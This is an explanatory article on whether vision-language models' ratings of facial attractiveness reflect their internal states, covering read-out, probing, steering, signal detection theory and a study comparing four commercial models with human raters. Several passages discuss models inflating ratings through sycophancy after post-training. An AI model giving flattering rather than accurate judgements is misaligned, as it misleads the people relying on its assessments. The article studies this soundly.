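# Do AI models' ratings of appearance reflect their internal representations?

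## How does a model turn a picture into a rating?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models, and people ask them to judge whether a photograph is any good or how attractive a face is. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen AI-powered apps and websites claim to evaluate people's looks. Users tend to take the resulting rating as the model's opinion, but whether it is one depends on how the model gets from the picture to the number.

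Suppose a user uploads a front-facing photograph of a face and asks a model to rate it from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"), replying with only the number. The model answers 5, one step above the middle of the scale. Grandas and colleagues used this 7-point scale with four commercial models.

### From pixels to probabilities

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, describe the usual route through them. The encoder cuts the photograph into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention lets each one draw on the others. For a given patch, attention computes a weight $a_j$ for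 every patch $j$ and adds up what those patches have to offer:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $q$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are vectors that the model computes from the patches, $d_k$ is the length of $q$ and $k_j$, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. After enough layers, a vector that initially encoded only a few pixels of eyelid can carry information about the whole face or the lighting.

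The connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process. In Qwen3-VL, an open family of models (Qwen, 2025), the connector compresses each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring vectors into one "visual token", so 1,024 vectors would become 256 tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which preserves fine visual detail as well as the encoder's more abstract output.

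The language model now has one sequence to work on: the visual tokens, then the words of the question. At each position it keeps a running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update, in slightly simplified form, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

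The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (a small network applied at each position separately) transforms what is already there. In the language model, attention cannot draw on later positions, so a word can draw on the picture and on earlier words, but words after the picture don't affect the vectors at the image positions. Those vectors are the same whether the user then asks about beauty, age or the colour of the wall. If they carry something like an evaluation of the face, it is there before the user's question. Text before the picture can affect them, and in the case above the instruction about rating faces may well come before the picture.

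The rating comes out at the last position in the sequence. The final layer leaves a vector $h$ there, and the model compares it, after a rescaling, with a stored vector $e_w$ for every entry $w$ in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score $z_w = e_w \cdot h$, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, call this last step, from final state to answer words, the *read-out*.

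### What a printed 5 leaves out

The network itself produces only a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one of those entries, such as "5".

Suppose 90% of the probability falls on the digits 1 to 7, and the other 10% on different openings, such as the "I" of "I can't rate people's appearance". Dividing each digit's probability by 0.90 gives a distribution over the ratings alone. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a study in which models grade written summaries from 1 to 5, uses this procedure and records the digits' total probability before the division. This total matters because if it is very small, the distribution describes an answer the model was unlikely to give.

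The table shows invented distributions for three faces.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most likely digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 5 | 4.85 |
| Face B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 5 | 5.50 |
| Face C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 4 | 4.90 |

The expected value is the average of the ratings, with each one weighted by its probability: $\sum_r r \cdot P(r)$. For face A it is

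$$2(0.02) + 3(0.08) + 4(0.27) + 5(0.36) + 6(0.20) + 7(0.07) = 4.85$$

If the model prints its most likely digit, faces A and B both get a 5, although their expected values are 0.65 apart. Face C gets a 4 and so ranks below face A, although its expected value is slightly higher than A's. *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, notes that many different distributions have the same most likely score, so they can't be distinguished by the printed score alone. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, describe this as a choice between the distribution's mode and its mean. The mean keeps more information, but it doesn't show how widely the probabilities spread, and using it treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7.

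Chat products often draw a digit at random according to the probabilities instead of printing the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likelier digits. Grandas and colleagues set it to 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, to approximate what an ordinary user gets. At that setting, face A would receive a 5 on about 36 calls in 100, a 4 on 27 and a 6 on 20. The average of many calls approaches the expected value, so a researcher who cannot see the probabilities can still estimate it by repeating the question. Grandas and colleagues did this, and they switched off the models' written reasoning. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the digit depends on whichever explanation it happened to write.

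### What training could teach about looks

Every vector a model computes in turning a picture into a rating depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Grandas and colleagues point out that the companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose their architecture, training data or later training in detail. Outsiders have learned what they know mostly from open models, which are a reasonable guide to the commercial ones but do not show exactly how those work.

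In *pre-training*, the first of two broad phases of training, the model receives huge amounts of text, much of it attached to images. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Qwen3-VL starts from an existing image encoder and language model. Its developers first trained only the connector between them, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, and then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens.

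Many of the captions come from the web. LAION-400M, for example, is a public collection of 400 million images with the text that web pages attached to them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) locates and labels the people in these images to trace how word–image pairings involving gender carry over from the data into two models, one that matches images with captions and one that generates images.

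A model can learn about looks from such data even if the data contains no ratings. Some portraits appear next to "gorgeous" or "stunning", and a model that predicts those words well has to pick up the visual features that go with them. Those features may track human taste quite closely, but it is the taste of people who write captions, about the sort of people who get photographed for the web. Grandas and colleagues describe that material as skewed towards Western, English-language, stock and celebrity imagery. Captions also lean positive in a way that laboratory ratings do not, since people who find a face plain seldom say so in a caption. A bias towards generous ratings could therefore enter during pre-training, before the model is trained to be polite.

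Qwen3-VL's developers had another model rewrite web captions into more detailed descriptions. This rewriting could remove words of praise or add new ones.

*Post-training* teaches a model that continues text to answer people. Qwen3-VL first learned to imitate about 1.2 million example exchanges. It then learned to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. If a question has a checkable answer, a fixed rule can determine the reward. For open-ended or subjective questions, Qwen describes a reward for "preference alignment", which covers helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style.

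A request to rate a face has no checkable answer, so post-training could mainly teach a model whether to comply, whether to give only a number, and how low a rating can politely go. A human judge, or a model standing in for one, might well mark down a reply that rates someone's selfie a 2. Grandas and colleagues raise this possibility when they connect face ratings with sycophancy, the tendency of models to give agreeable answers after training on human feedback.

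Post-training changes weights at many depths of the network, and nothing in the procedure confines its effects to the last step. It could leave the model's internal states mostly as they were and change only how the model converts them into a rating, or it could also change the information about the face in those states.

### Representation, report, probe and steering

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to compare a model's answer with what the model computes while producing it. A *report* is the answer a model gives when someone asks for a judgement. It can be a number (such as the 5), a word or a choice between two pictures.

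An *internal state* is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position. In the language models that Li and colleagues study, this vector has 1,024 numbers in the smallest Qwen model and 5,120 in the largest. An *internal representation* of attractiveness is information about attractiveness that these states carry and that can affect what the model does. Barez and colleagues likewise require what they call a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

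A *probe* tests the first half. The researcher runs the model on, say, two thousand pictures that people have already rated, saves the internal states, and fits a simple predictor of the human scores, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The researcher then tests the predictor on new pictures. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, fit probes like this to people's aesthetic scores for photographs, using states from the image encoder and from both the image and text positions inside the language model.

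A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe's weights come from the researcher's labels, and the model's later layers may never compute a similar weighted sum. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing, which stays readable although nothing later in the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from an image model that counts objects. In the model's last layer, the count is easy to decode from the vectors at the objects' positions, but those vectors no longer influence the answer.

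A probe can also succeed by decoding something other than the property it was fitted to. If raters prefer younger faces, a probe fitted to attractiveness may largely be decoding age. A flexible enough probe can also fit patterns unrelated to the property, so careful researchers fit another probe to randomly shuffled labels and report how much better the real one does. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a weighted sum may miss information that the state holds in a more complicated form.

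*Steering* tests the second half of the definition. The researcher might average the internal states for faces that people rated highly, subtract the average for faces they rated low, and call the difference $v$. Adding it to the state for a new face, at a chosen strength $\alpha$, gives

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

and the rest of the network runs on from there. If the probabilities of 6 and 7 rise as $\alpha$ grows, and fall when the researcher subtracts $v$ instead, then the direction influences the report.

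It is harder to tell exactly what the direction represents. Barez and colleagues warn that one intervention can change several features at once. Late in the network, $v$ might simply favour high digits, in which case it would raise the rating of a car park as readily as that of a face. The reverse experiment deletes a direction to see whether the answer changes, but an unchanged answer is inconclusive because the model may carry the same information elsewhere. Both experiments, like probing, require access to a model's internal states, which the public services for commercial models don't offer, so outsiders can study those models only through their reports.

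When a vision-language model rates a face 5, does the rating reflect an evaluation that the model represents internally and that people would share, or a way of answering that training added?

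## What could explain a gap between a model's rating and its internal state?

Suppose people give a face an average rating of 3 out of 7 and a model gives it a 5. The gap could come from how the model represents the face, or from the steps that turn this representation into a digit. To keep the two apart, write the report as

$$y = g(r) + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the rating and $r$ is the internal value, a single number for how attractive the face is according to the model's internal representation. The function $g$ converts internal values into ratings. The noise covers whatever varies when the model rates the same face again, such as which digit is randomly sampled.

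Psychologists describe human ratings in the same way. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) call $g$ a judgment function. They note that replacing a 9-point scale with a 20-point one changes the responses, but nobody would suppose that it changes the sensation. They assume that $g$ preserves order, but not that it is linear. Birnbaum (1982) adds that its exact form depends on the range of stimuli and of available responses. So $g$ depends on both the rater and the task, and a model could give higher ratings under one prompt than another without any change in $r$.

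### Four explanations of a rating

In a *faithful report*, the model's internal values match people's judgements and $g$ only puts them on the 1–7 scale. The model's ratings should then agree with people's in both order and level. Commercial models rate faces higher than people do, so faithful reporting is unlikely to fully explain their ratings.

With a *trained reporting bias*, the internal values still match people's judgements, but post-training has changed $g$, for example by making low ratings less likely. Grandas and colleagues describe one way this could happen. In their pilot tests, some models refused to rate faces until the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. They suggest that the tendency to refuse may have persisted despite the instruction and reduced the chance of a 2 more than the chance of a 6. They also mention that companies run filters outside their models,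 which can block or rewrite an answer. Such a filter could raise ratings without any bias in the model itself, but nobody has established that filters affect attractiveness ratings.

*Read-out loss* can occur without any training in kindness. The model has the information but uses it badly in the last step, when it produces an answer. Li and colleagues found an example in five small open models that judged the technical quality of photographs. A probe could decode quality from the models' final state much better than their answers conveyed it. Compared with human opinion, the answers weighted colourfulness too heavily and sharpness too lightly, so they partly reflected something other than quality.

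The remaining explanation is that the model has a *different representation* from people's that happens to produce similar answers. A model might represent how closely a face resembles portraits with flattering captions. This would match human taste well on some sets of photographs and poorly on others. Grandas and colleagues warn that agreement in ratings is not evidence of a shared way of perceiving faces. The model may also differ from people only in what it compares a face with. Their scale compares a face with the average, and a model trained on huge numbers of badly lit snapshots may have a lower average than a person's. A neutral studio portrait would then get a high internal value, and a rating of 5 would report that value accurately.

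These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. A model's internal judgments of appearance could be somewhat unusual, its rating could reflect them only partly, and the model could also raise that rating by a point to be polite.

### Five faces

Suppose a model's internal values for five faces exactly match their mean human ratings of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5. For a face with internal value $r$, the model reports $y = 3.4 + 0.4r$ with no noise.

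| Face | Mean human rating | Model's rating | Model's rating with a bonus of 0.3 for J and L |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| K | 2.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| L | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| M | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| N | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mean | 3.1 | 4.64 | 4.76 |

Without the bonus, the model puts the faces in the correct order, so Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores, is 1. But the scores themselves agree poorly. The mean has risen from 3.1 to 4.64, and the range has shrunk from 2.5 points to 1. Face J gains 2.2 points, while face N gains only 0.7. An intraclass correlation, which also drops when the scores themselves differ, is about 0.22, where 1 would mean identical scores.

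It is tempting to conclude that this model has a trained bias, since the example says that its internal values match people's. But somebody who saw only the ratings wouldn't know that. Consider a second model whose internal values are themselves 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.2, and which reports them unchanged. Its ratings are identical. So are those of a third model with internal values of $1 + 0.8h$, where $h$ is the human mean, and reports of $2.9 + 0.5r$:

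$$2.9 + 0.5(1 + 0.8h) = 3.4 + 0.4h$$

If a model's internal value for a face is a function $f$ of the mean human rating $h$, and the model's own rating is a function $g$ of that internal value, we can learn only the combination $g(f(h))$ from the ratings. Countless pairs of $f$ and $g$ give the same combination, so collecting more faces or asking about each face more often doesn't help tell them apart.

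An ordinary probe can't distinguish these three models either. Fitted to the human ratings, it would return 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5 for all of them, because the fit rescales its output to match those ratings. A direction in a model's internal states has no zero point or unit of its own, so an internal value can be "too high" only relative to something else, such as the value for a face that the model treats as average.

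If faces J and L belong to one group and the model adds 0.3 to the rating of everyone in that group, J overtakes K, L overtakes M, and Spearman's correlation falls to 0.8. The bonus changes the order because the model has reduced the gap between these neighbouring faces to 0.2 points. On the human scale the gap is 0.5, so the same bonus would not have reordered them.

With a bonus like this, two faces with the same internal value $r$ can get different ratings. Grandas and colleagues speculate that post-training may do something similar, by reducing differences between genders and ethnic groups but not the effect of age. If a model's ratings rank faces in a different order from people's ratings, that rules out one simple account, in which the model shares people's judgements and raises every rating in a way that keeps their order. But it doesn't show whether the bonus is added when the model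 produces a rating or is already part of the internal values.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes an observer's *sensitivity* (how well the observer can tell two kinds of thing apart) from the observer's *criterion* (how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes).

To apply it here, replace the 7-point scale with the question "Is this face attractive?" and use two sets of faces, one that people rated high and one that they rated low. Let $H$ be the share of the high set that gets a yes, and $F$ the share of the low set that does. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas:

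$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.841) = 1$. Suppose a group of people answer yes to 69.1% of the high set and 30.9% of the low set, while a model answers yes to 97.7% and 84.1%. Both have a sensitivity $d'$ of 1, so the model tells the two sets apart as well as the people do. The people's $c$ is 0 and the model's is −1.5, where a negative value means a lean towards yes.

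Human reports can lean the other way. Nartker and colleagues studied how people miss an unexpected object while busy with another task. In one experiment, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual, yet 63.6% of those people correctly chose the side where an extra red line had appeared, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another, 71% of people shown an object said they had noticed something, as did about 7% of those shown nothing. This gives a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 2 and a bias ($c$) of 0.45, so participants leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing.

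A small language model provides a more extreme case. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with an invalid one, the valid one had the larger difference between logits ("YES" minus "NO") about 89% of the time. The differences were all on the yes side, on average 4.6 standard deviations past the point where the answer would switch. Subtracting one constant from them raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

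The model already had the same lean before post-training, at 2.6 standard deviations, although a 4-billion-parameter version did not. An agreeable answer therefore does not prove that a model was trained to be agreeable. The task was logic and the models were small, but the same could be true of generous ratings. Finding out would require comparing the model before and after post-training.

Training can move a criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how open language models decide whether a situation calls for action. Steering moved the criterion, and training a model to imitate its own steered copy built the shift into its weights. Neither steering nor training changed sensitivity significantly. A trained reporting bias that raises ratings but preserves their order would look much like this.

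Post-training can also reduce sensitivity, though. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared how well six open language models could tell whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, before and after post-training. The $d'$ of their answers fell by 0.34 on average. Probes trained on the original models' states at the positions of the text worked about as well on the post-trained models, so most of the loss was not in how the models represented the text.

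Some answers even had a negative $d'$, such as Qwen3 8B's −1.01 on newspaper articles after post-training. As Laubrock points out, a general lean towards "human" can't make $d'$ negative, because it moves the evidence for every text by the same amount. The models must have been treating some signs of human writing as signs of AI. This is a more severe version of the bonus for faces J and L, and it means post-training can put a model's judgements in the wrong order as well as shift them all in one direction.

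### Where the analogy fails

Even in people, $d'$ and $c$ don't reliably separate a change in representation from a change in reporting, as Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer. Suppose an observer sorts lines of 5 and 7 cm into short and long, and calls a line long if it looks longer than 6 cm. If the tails make both lines look 0.8 cm longer, the observer says "long" more often. An observer who sees the lines correctly but lowers the boundary to 5.2 cm gives the same pattern of answers. In both cases $c$ changes and $d'$ stays the same, although only the first observer has an illusion.

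As in the problem of the five faces, a model whose internal values are all high and a model that adds a constant to its answers have the same $d'$ and the same $c$. Witt and colleagues note that a perceptual bias does change $d'$ if some trials contain no stimulus, because the bias affects only the trials with one. This exception doesn't apply to attractiveness, because every face has some level of it.

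A single criterion also can't describe a compressed scale, because a 7-point scale has six boundaries between neighbouring ratings, and a model may place each of them differently from people. Compression reduces sensitivity if noise enters after it, but not if the noise enters before. Suppose faces J and K are 0.5 points apart before compression and 0.2 points apart after it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise comes after compression, as the random draw of a digit does, $d'$ between the faces is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If it comes before, compression shrinks the noise along with the gap, and $d'$ remains 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

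For a model, much of this noise depends on temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing the temperature works like changing the criterion in three language models that answered factual questions. Raising the temperature changed the criterion but also increased sensitivity, so a researcher can't treat temperature as a pure measure of caution.

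The most basic difference is that signal detection theory needs a correct answer. There is one when the task is to judge whether a line is 5 or 7 cm long, or whether a conclusion follows. For attractiveness, the average rating of a human panel has to stand in for it. A model that discriminates well but by different standards from the panel's would therefore get a low $d'$, as would a model that discriminates poorly.

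### The model's own evaluation or a prediction of people's?

None of this determines whether the internal value represents the model's own evaluation of the face or its prediction of what people would say about it. People can have both at once. Someone may know that an actor is widely considered handsome and not find him so. Grandas and colleagues asked the models to rate "how attractive you think this face is", and a model could answer with either.

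A model's rating may be a prediction of what people would say, since pre-training teaches a model to predict what people wrote. Post-training may also teach it to predict which rating people will accept. A prediction of human opinion can still serve as the model's own evaluation if the model relies on it in its own choices. A reasonable test is whether it affects what the model does when nobody has asked for a rating or for other people's views, such as which of two portraits it picks for a poster. Passing this test doesn't require the model to feel anything.

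The question applies to all four explanations, since a rating could be a faithful report of a prediction or a biased report of the model's own evaluation. High agreement with people doesn't show whether the model is predicting or evaluating. Grandas and colleagues cite research in which shared taste accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in people's attractiveness ratings and individual taste for the other 40%. A good prediction of the average would therefore agree with the average better than most individuals do, but so would the evaluation of a rater with very typical taste.

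Asking the model which one it is reporting gives weak evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as the model that gave them. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) looks at answers that models can recognise but fail to produce. Across six models, the number of times a model reported this state ranged from 10 to 1,142, while the number of actual cases ranged from 187 to 395. How often a model reported the state had more to do with its model family than with the state itself. Using a phrase like "in my view" may also be a habit of the model family.

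Internal states are also difficult to read. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numeric reports about their own emotional states, cautions that a probe applied where the model produces its rating may pick up the rating itself. A probe at the picture's token positions avoids this if no instruction about rating comes earlier, but it could still be decoding how people usually describe that kind of face.

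## How closely do models' ratings of faces match people's?

Grandas and colleagues describe their study as the first to compare several leading commercial models with people on facial attractiveness. They used the Face Research Lab London Set, a public collection of 102 photographs of adults facing the camera with neutral expressions in the same lighting. An earlier online survey had collected ratings from 2,513 people, who scored each face once. GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 then rated the same photographs on the same 7-point scale. Each call contained only one photograph, so no rating could depend on the other faces.

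| Rater | Mean rating | Rank agreement with the human average | Rank agreement with individual people | Absolute agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | 4.41, 4.53 and 4.69 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.43 to 0.46 | at most 0.19 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

Here, Spearman's correlation measures rank agreement, and an intraclass correlation measures absolute agreement. The 0.59 for people is the agreement between each person's ratings and the average of everyone else's.

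All five authors work for Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, so they have a commercial interest in how well free chatbots do the same job. However, they registered their research questions and analysis plan before collecting the ratings, and anyone can repeat the test because the photographs are public. The results apply to the model versions tested. The Claude model dates from May 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for newer models. Rao, Luximon and Zhang (2026), in *DisFace3DNet*, had the newer GPT-5.5 score aspects of 5,500 other faces, such as skin and hair, but they used those scores only to train another network.

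### The order of the faces

GPT, Claude and Gemini reproduced people's average ranking of the faces better than a typical person did, and Grok did about as well as a typical person. Those first three models also agreed with individual people more than people agreed with one another, but this follows almost entirely from their closeness to the average ranking.

Suppose that each person's ratings combine a common order with departures of their own, and that one person's departures are unrelated to anyone else's or to the model's. The correlation between two raters is then the product of their correlations with the human average:

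$$\text{two people: } 0.59 \times 0.59 \approx 0.35$$
$$\text{GPT, Claude or Gemini and a person: } 0.75 \times 0.59 \approx 0.44$$
$$\text{Grok and a person: } 0.58 \times 0.59 \approx 0.34$$

The rule is exact only for linear correlations, but it closely matches the values in the table. So the models' ratings follow what people have in common, and nothing suggests that they capture any particular person's taste. They don't strongly favour one group's taste either. When Grandas and colleagues divided the raters by sex, age and sexual preference, the average of the four models correlated between 0.40 and 0.49 with the people in each group.

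The same calculation underestimates how closely pairs of models agree. If two models had only the human ranking in common, they would correlate at about 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. The six pairs correlated at between 0.69 and 0.86, so the models must share something that the human average lacks. It could be a similar internal representation of faces, since they probably learned from similar web pictures, or similar answering habits from similar post-training.

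### Shared and private taste

A correlation of only 0.35 between two people leaves a lot of disagreement. Some of it is inconsistency, since people don't give a face the same rating every time, and some is a stable difference in taste. To separate the two, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 male faces twice, a week apart. They asked about half of the women to follow their own taste. In that group, differences between the faces that all the women recognised had a variance of 1.18. This is *shared taste*. Stable preferences of particular women for particular faces had a variance of 0.68, and this is *private taste*. Its share is

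$$\frac{0.68}{0.68 + 1.18} \approx 0.37$$

The share due to private taste rises to 0.44 if a woman's general tendency to rate high or low also counts as taste. Private taste therefore accounts for roughly 40% for faces, and shared taste for 60%. For abstract paintings, private taste accounts for about 75%.

Grandas and colleagues also attribute the 60/40 split to an earlier study by Hönekopp, but Leder and colleagues report that he found shared and private taste about equally important. The split also depends on which faces people rate. When the faces are all about equally attractive, people have little to agree on, so private taste looks more important.

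Averaging ratings over many people hides differences in individual taste. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, criticise the most common measure of agreement, Cronbach's alpha, because it rises as researchers add raters, even if the raters agree no more than before. In the London Set, an extreme case, 2,500 raters correlate at 0.35 with one another, but their average ratings are almost perfectly reliable (above 0.999), so a second group of similar people would put the faces in nearly the same order. These averages measure the population's shared taste very well but predict one person's taste poorly.

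Raters from another population might also give a different average rating. The London raters, whose ethnicity was not recorded, were mostly young; 62% were women, and 56% were attracted primarily to men.

Results from specialised networks trained on human ratings show how much the choice of raters and photographs can matter. Rao and colleagues list networks whose predictions have correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 with the average human rating on one widely used set of Asian and White faces. The networks had not seen the test photographs, but they had learned from ratings of thousands of others in the same set.

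Agreement is much lower when such networks are tested on new pictures and against new raters. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared three automated measures of attractiveness with ratings by 550 US adults and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.61. One network gave slightly higher scores to faces that image generators had produced from prompts for men, while another scored those from prompts for women higher by almost a standard deviation. Many of the pictures were AI-generated, which may have made the task harder. Still, 0.75 is a good result by comparison for general-purpose models that nobody had fitted to the London raters.

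### How averaging helps the models

Grandas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with a typical person is not quite fair. They averaged each model's ratings over several runs, but each person rated each face once.

In a pilot, they estimated the reliability of a single run, which is the share of the variation in its ratings that comes from stable differences between faces and not from chance. For Claude it was 0.79. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ runs when a single run has reliability $r$:

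$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

For six runs of Claude, this is

$$R_6 = \frac{6(0.79)}{1 + 5(0.79)} = \frac{4.74}{4.95} \approx 0.96$$

The target reliability was 0.95, and five runs would have just missed it. GPT also needed six runs, Gemini needed nine, and Grok, which had a single-run reliability of 0.32, needed 41.

Random noise lowers a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability, so it's possible to estimate how well a single run would have done. For Claude and Grok, the estimates are

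$$0.75\sqrt{\frac{0.79}{0.96}} \approx 0.68 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.58\sqrt{\frac{0.32}{0.95}} \approx 0.34$$

A single run of Claude would still follow the average human ranking more closely than a typical person does (0.59). A single run of Grok would follow it much less closely. Someone who uploads a selfie and asks once gets one of these noisier single-run ratings.

Removing the noise from people's ratings also makes the comparison fairer. In the study by Leder and colleagues, each woman's first and second ratings of the faces had a correlation of 0.80 on average. If the London raters were equally consistent, averaging many ratings by the same person would raise the typical correlation with everyone else from 0.59 to about 0.66. That is still below 0.75, because averaging a person's ratings doesn't remove their private taste.

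Noise may also help explain why an earlier test was less favourable to a model. Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, first showed ChatGPT pairs of faces in which people had rated one face high and the other low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, reports that ChatGPT agreed with people on more than 85% of 360 pairs, and on nearly every pair for attractiveness. However, choosing between extremes is easy, and it can't show whether ratings are too high.

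Kramer then had ChatGPT and 63 people rate 40 White faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the human average and 0.36 with individual people's ratings. Its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people. In this study, people agreed with one another more than ChatGPT agreed with them, the opposite of the London result.

Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.64 gives 0.65, an estimate of what ChatGPT would have scored if Kramer had averaged many runs. That closes more than half of the gap between 0.52 and 0.75. Newer models, different faces or training data could account for the rest. The later models may have been trained on the London Set, which has been public since 2017, whereas Kramer's photographs came from the Chicago Face Database, whose image files are not openly available online.

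### Higher ratings in a narrower range

The four models' average ratings were between 1.4 and 2.2 points higher than people's, which is the main reason for their poor absolute agreement. Unusually harsh London raters are unlikely to explain the gap. US adults in the study by Alvero and colleagues gave photographs of ordinary people an average of 3.10 out of 7, and the women Leder and colleagues asked to rate by their own taste gave an average of 2.97.

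The models rate faces more generously than people do, but people's ratings aren't a neutral standard. The scale's midpoint of 4 presumably means average, and people rated the London faces about a point below it. GPT's mean of 4.41 is closer to the midpoint, but the scale alone isn't enough to determine whose ratings are right.

Besides sycophancy and a leftover tendency to refuse, the high ratings might also come from overestimating how highly other people would rate the faces. Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate the faces as people in general would. Their ratings averaged 3.79, compared with 2.97 in the first half, but the two groups ranked the faces in nearly the same order, and their average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98. The women knew which faces others would prefer but overestimated how highly others would rate them.

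A model that predicts other people's ratings could make the same mistake without being trained to be polite. An error of 0.8 points would account for more than half of GPT's gap, but much less of Grok's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the women all rated male faces and nobody has tried both instructions on these four models.

The models also used less of the scale. None of them ever gave a 1, and only Grok gave a 7. The standard deviation of their ratings was between 0.66 and 0.87, compared with 1.57 for people. But the human figure includes disagreement between people about the same face, which makes the difference look larger than it is. The absolute agreement of 0.27 between people implies that only about 27% of the variance in their ratings comes from the faces. On that basis, the average human ratings of the 102 faces have a standard deviation of roughly

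$$\sqrt{0.27 \times 1.57^2} \approx 0.82$$

If the published figures for the models come from single runs, removing the noise in the same way gives about 0.59 for Claude and GPT, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.49 for Grok. The models compress the differences between faces by roughly 15% to 40%.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

The models' ratings showed a much smaller gap between male and female faces than people's did, but a similar effect of age. Compression would have shrunk every difference between faces in the same proportion. People rated male faces 0.65 points lower than female faces of the same age and ethnicity, while the models rated them only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. Human ratings fell by 0.04 points for each additional year of age, and the decline was statistically indistinguishable from this in every model except Grok, where it was slightly smaller.

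So a formula for converting the average human rating of a face into a model's rating would also have to account for whether the face is a man's or a woman's. All four models reduced the gender gap by a similar amount, which may be part of what they share with one another but not with people.

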